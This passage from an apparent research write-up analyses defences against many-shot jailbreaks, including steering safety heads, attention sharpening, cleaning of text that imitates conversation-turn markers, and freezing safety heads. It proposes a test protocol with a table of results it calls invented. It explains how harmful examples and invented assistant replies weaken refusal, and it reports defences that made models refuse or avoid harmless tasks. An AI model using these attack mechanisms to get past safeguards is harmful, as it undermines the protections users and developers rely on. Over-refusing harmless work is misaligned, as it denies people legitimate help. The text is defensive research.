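The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the choice of heads produces the safety gain. It also shows that much of the loss in instruction following depends little on that choice. Qwen's IFEval score fell by 7.4 points when steering with random heads and by 10.9 with the selected heads.

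Steering could harm few-shot learning if the continuation heads also help the model follow examples. In a harmless prompt with ten pairs of opposites, for example, the right next word might have a base logit of 3.0 and the best wrong word 2.0. Amplifying the safety heads changes neither logit, but amplifying the continuation heads raises the right word's logit to 5.5 because they promote whatever continues the pattern. With α = 0.5, the right word's combined logit is 3.0 + 0.5 · (3.0 − 5.5) = 1.75, which is below the wrong word's unchanged logit of 2.0, so the model now favors the wrong word.

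If the continuation heads support only fluent writing, this problem may not arise. The MMLU and IFEval scores don't show whether that is true, because neither test depends on picking up a pattern from the prompt.

The distilled version is less likely to have this problem. It was trained only on harmful requests, so it was not trained to copy the steered model's behaviour on harmless ones, which may be why its IFEval scores recovered. But its added weights might block harmful compliance without involving the safety heads. A good few-shot score for the distilled version would therefore show that the defence is safe to use, but not that safety heads and few-shot heads are separate.

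### Restoring attention to the request

Hu and colleagues responded to attention slipping by making every head more selective. They divide the attention scores by a temperature T below 1 before applying softmax:

weights = softmax(scores / T)

The toy head with scores of 0, 2 and 1 normally gives its three tokens weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Sharpening with T = 0.5 changes the weights to 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. Sharpening needs no training or extra computation, and it made several kinds of jailbreak less successful in all four models tested.

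In the dilution example, sharpening attention with a temperature of 0.5 would square every weight before softmax divides by the total. If the request, the other text and each example count as one token each, this would raise the request's share of attention with 64 examples from 19% to 76%. It works only because the request scored higher than the examples. If each example contained a question that scored as high as the request, the request would get about 1.5% with or without sharpening.

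The same change could make it harder to learn from many examples. Suppose a head attends to the answers of ten harmless examples, with a score of 2 for one and 1 for each of the others. A common measure of how many examples the head effectively uses is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Temperature | Weight on the top example | Weight on each other example | Effective number of examples |
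|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 4.2 |

Whether this matters depends on the task. Sharper attention might even help when one example is enough to determine the answer, as in copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. When the model has to combine evidence from many noisy examples, it would have half as many to use. The damage could be worse in prompts with hundreds of examples, where small differences in score would determine which few the head attends to.

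Hu and colleagues checked ordinary performance with AlpacaEval, which compares answers to single instructions. That test would not reveal the problem.

It is also uncertain whether sharpening works by restoring attention. Gautam and colleagues measured how much of three models' attention went to jailbreak text wrapped around a harmful request. The wrapping drew attention away from the request by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Their averages could hide a difference in a few important heads, and they did not test many-shot prompts. Even so, the result suggests that a loss of attention alone does not explain compliance.

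In the same paper, Gautam and colleagues trained models to keep each head's attention similar with and without the wrapping. Across five models, this lowered the average attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 23% to 16%. But in Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything, the rate rose from 2% to 22%. If this training were extended to prompts with examples, a model might learn to attend as if the examples were absent and stop learning from them. The training pairs would have to include harmless examples that the model should still use.

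### A defence that was tested on learning from examples

Ackerman and Panickssery's 2025 defence combines two measures. The first removes or alters input text that imitates the markers between conversation turns, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off invented replies as the assistant's own. The second fine-tunes the model to respond properly to many-shot prompts. Each measure helped somewhat, and together they greatly weakened the attack.

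The protected model could still learn from harmless examples, which is the best available evidence that a defence can separate harmless examples from harmful ones.

The success of input cleaning or fine-tuning gives little information about whether safety and few-shot learning share heads. Input cleaning happens before the model processes the prompt, so it could work equally well whether the heads are shared or separate. Fine-tuning could have changed the safety heads, the few-shot heads or a later component that combines their signals. Comparing the heads' outputs before and after fine-tuning, on both harmful and harmless examples, would help identify which of these changed.

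Such training can have broader effects than intended. A list of innocuous biographical facts in a prompt can lead a model to answer as the person described. In a related experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma-3-27B to resist this, using only facts about one harmful historical figure. With two of their four training methods, the model stopped adopting any of the 44 personas they tested, including harmless cultural figures.

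Users may not miss this behaviour, since the prompts never asked the model to play a role. But training on a single harmful case had stopped the model from responding to a whole kind of context, including harmless cases. A few-shot test of a many-shot defence should therefore include both short lists of word pairs and harmless prompts that closely resemble the attack, such as long conversations with a consistent pattern of replies.

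### What freezing safety heads would do

A developer could try to protect safety heads by freezing their weights, so that later training cannot change them. A softer version is to regularise the weights, which means adding a penalty for moving them:

L = L(task) + λ · Σₕ ‖Wₕ − Wₕ(original)‖²

The sum covers the chosen safety heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for changing them. A very large λ has nearly the same effect as freezing them.

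Freezing the safety heads' weights would not stop a many-shot jailbreak, because a prompt changes the model's activations, not its weights. A frozen head could still produce a weaker refusal signal after 256 harmful examples. Freezing could keep later fine-tuning from weakening refusal, but the protection would be incomplete because the frozen heads would still receive altered inputs from earlier layers. Much of what safety training adds also seems to lie outside the attention weights, at least in Llama-2.

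For the same reason, freezing would not disable few-shot learning even if the heads were shared. Their weights would not change, so most of the few-shot ability they support would remain. However, the developer could no longer improve few-shot learning through those heads in later training.

Blocking a many-shot attack means stabilising the heads' outputs. One way is to hold each safety head's output at the value it has when the request appears alone. Another is to train the model with a penalty on changes along the refusal direction only:

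P = Σₕ {[Oₕ(request after examples) − Oₕ(request alone)] · r}²

Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. Suppose the toy head writes (3.0, 1.5) for a harmful request alone and (0.6, 2.5) for the same request after 64 harmful examples. If r is (1, 0), the penalty is (0.6 − 3.0)² = 5.76. The change from 1.5 to 2.5 adds nothing to the penalty, so the head can still carry information about the examples.

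| Intervention on safety heads | If few-shot heads are the same heads | If they are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | few-shot ability mostly stays but is harder to improve | little effect on few-shot learning |
| Hold the whole output fixed | few-shot accuracy falls | little effect on few-shot learning |
| Penalise change along the refusal direction | a smaller loss, if task information lies in other directions | little effect on few-shot learning |

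The last option is the most promising for shared heads, but it could still affect some harmless tasks. A model that learns from examples to classify messages as safe or dangerous might represent that task partly along the refusal direction. Applying the penalty only to harmful requests would reduce this risk.

If the safety heads and the few-shot heads are separate, protecting the safety heads would do less harm to benign few-shot learning. The protection could still fail if both sets feed the same later component. The developer would then have to intervene on that component or on the few-shot heads, which again risks harming benign learning.

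### How to test a protection

The two-way ablation would show whether removing one set of heads harms the other behaviour. A developer also needs to know whether a particular protection harms benign few-shot learning, which requires measuring the same model's few-shot performance before and after applying the protection. Llama-3.1-8B would suit this test better than Llama-2, whose shorter context window limits the number of examples in the prompt.

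1. Choose the safety heads using one collection of harmful requests, and keep a separate collection for testing.
2. Prepare four versions of the model: the original, one trained on the same data without protection, one with the safety heads protected, and one with an equal number of random heads protected, matched for layer and output size.
3. Measure accuracy on harmless tasks with 0, 10, 64 and 256 examples. Include tasks with invented labels, which the model can learn only from the prompt, and tasks that depend on induction.
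4. Measure the attack success rate with the same numbers of harmful examples, in prompts of similar length.
5. Measure how often each version refuses a harmless request, both alone and after a long series of examples. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Testing harmless in-context learning with both 10 and 256 examples matters because a defence could impair it at only one of those sizes. For instance, sharpening attention might leave the model enough capacity to learn from ten examples but not from hundreds. The results below are invented and assume 30% accuracy without examples in every case.

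| Version | Attack success with 256 examples | Harmless accuracy, 10 examples | Harmless accuracy, 256 examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 80% | 86% | baseline |
| Result A | 10% | 79% | 86% | the protection spares learning from examples |
| Result B | 10% | 55% | 57% | the protection impairs learning from examples generally |
| Result C | 10% | 80% | 68% | the protection impairs learning from long prompts |
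| Result D | 58% | 80% | 86% | the protection does not stop the attack |

With only a ten-shot test, results A and C would look almost the same. With only MMLU, result B might pass as well.

The test needs enough prompts to detect a modest loss. With 1,900 harmless prompts and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. With 200 harmful requests and a success rate of 50%, it is about 7 points. Before seeing the results, researchers should decide how large a loss of few-shot accuracy they would accept.

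Researchers could also fit the power law from Anil and colleagues separately to harmful and harmless examples. A selective defence would lower the exponent α only for the harmful ones. The fits could reveal slower learning from harmless examples even if accuracy on easy tasks looked normal.

The version with random heads protected would help explain any loss in few-shot accuracy. If protecting the safety heads lowers accuracy but protecting the matched random heads does not, the safety heads probably support few-shot learning too. If both versions lose about the same amount, the method of protection is more likely the cause, and a gentler method might avoid the loss.
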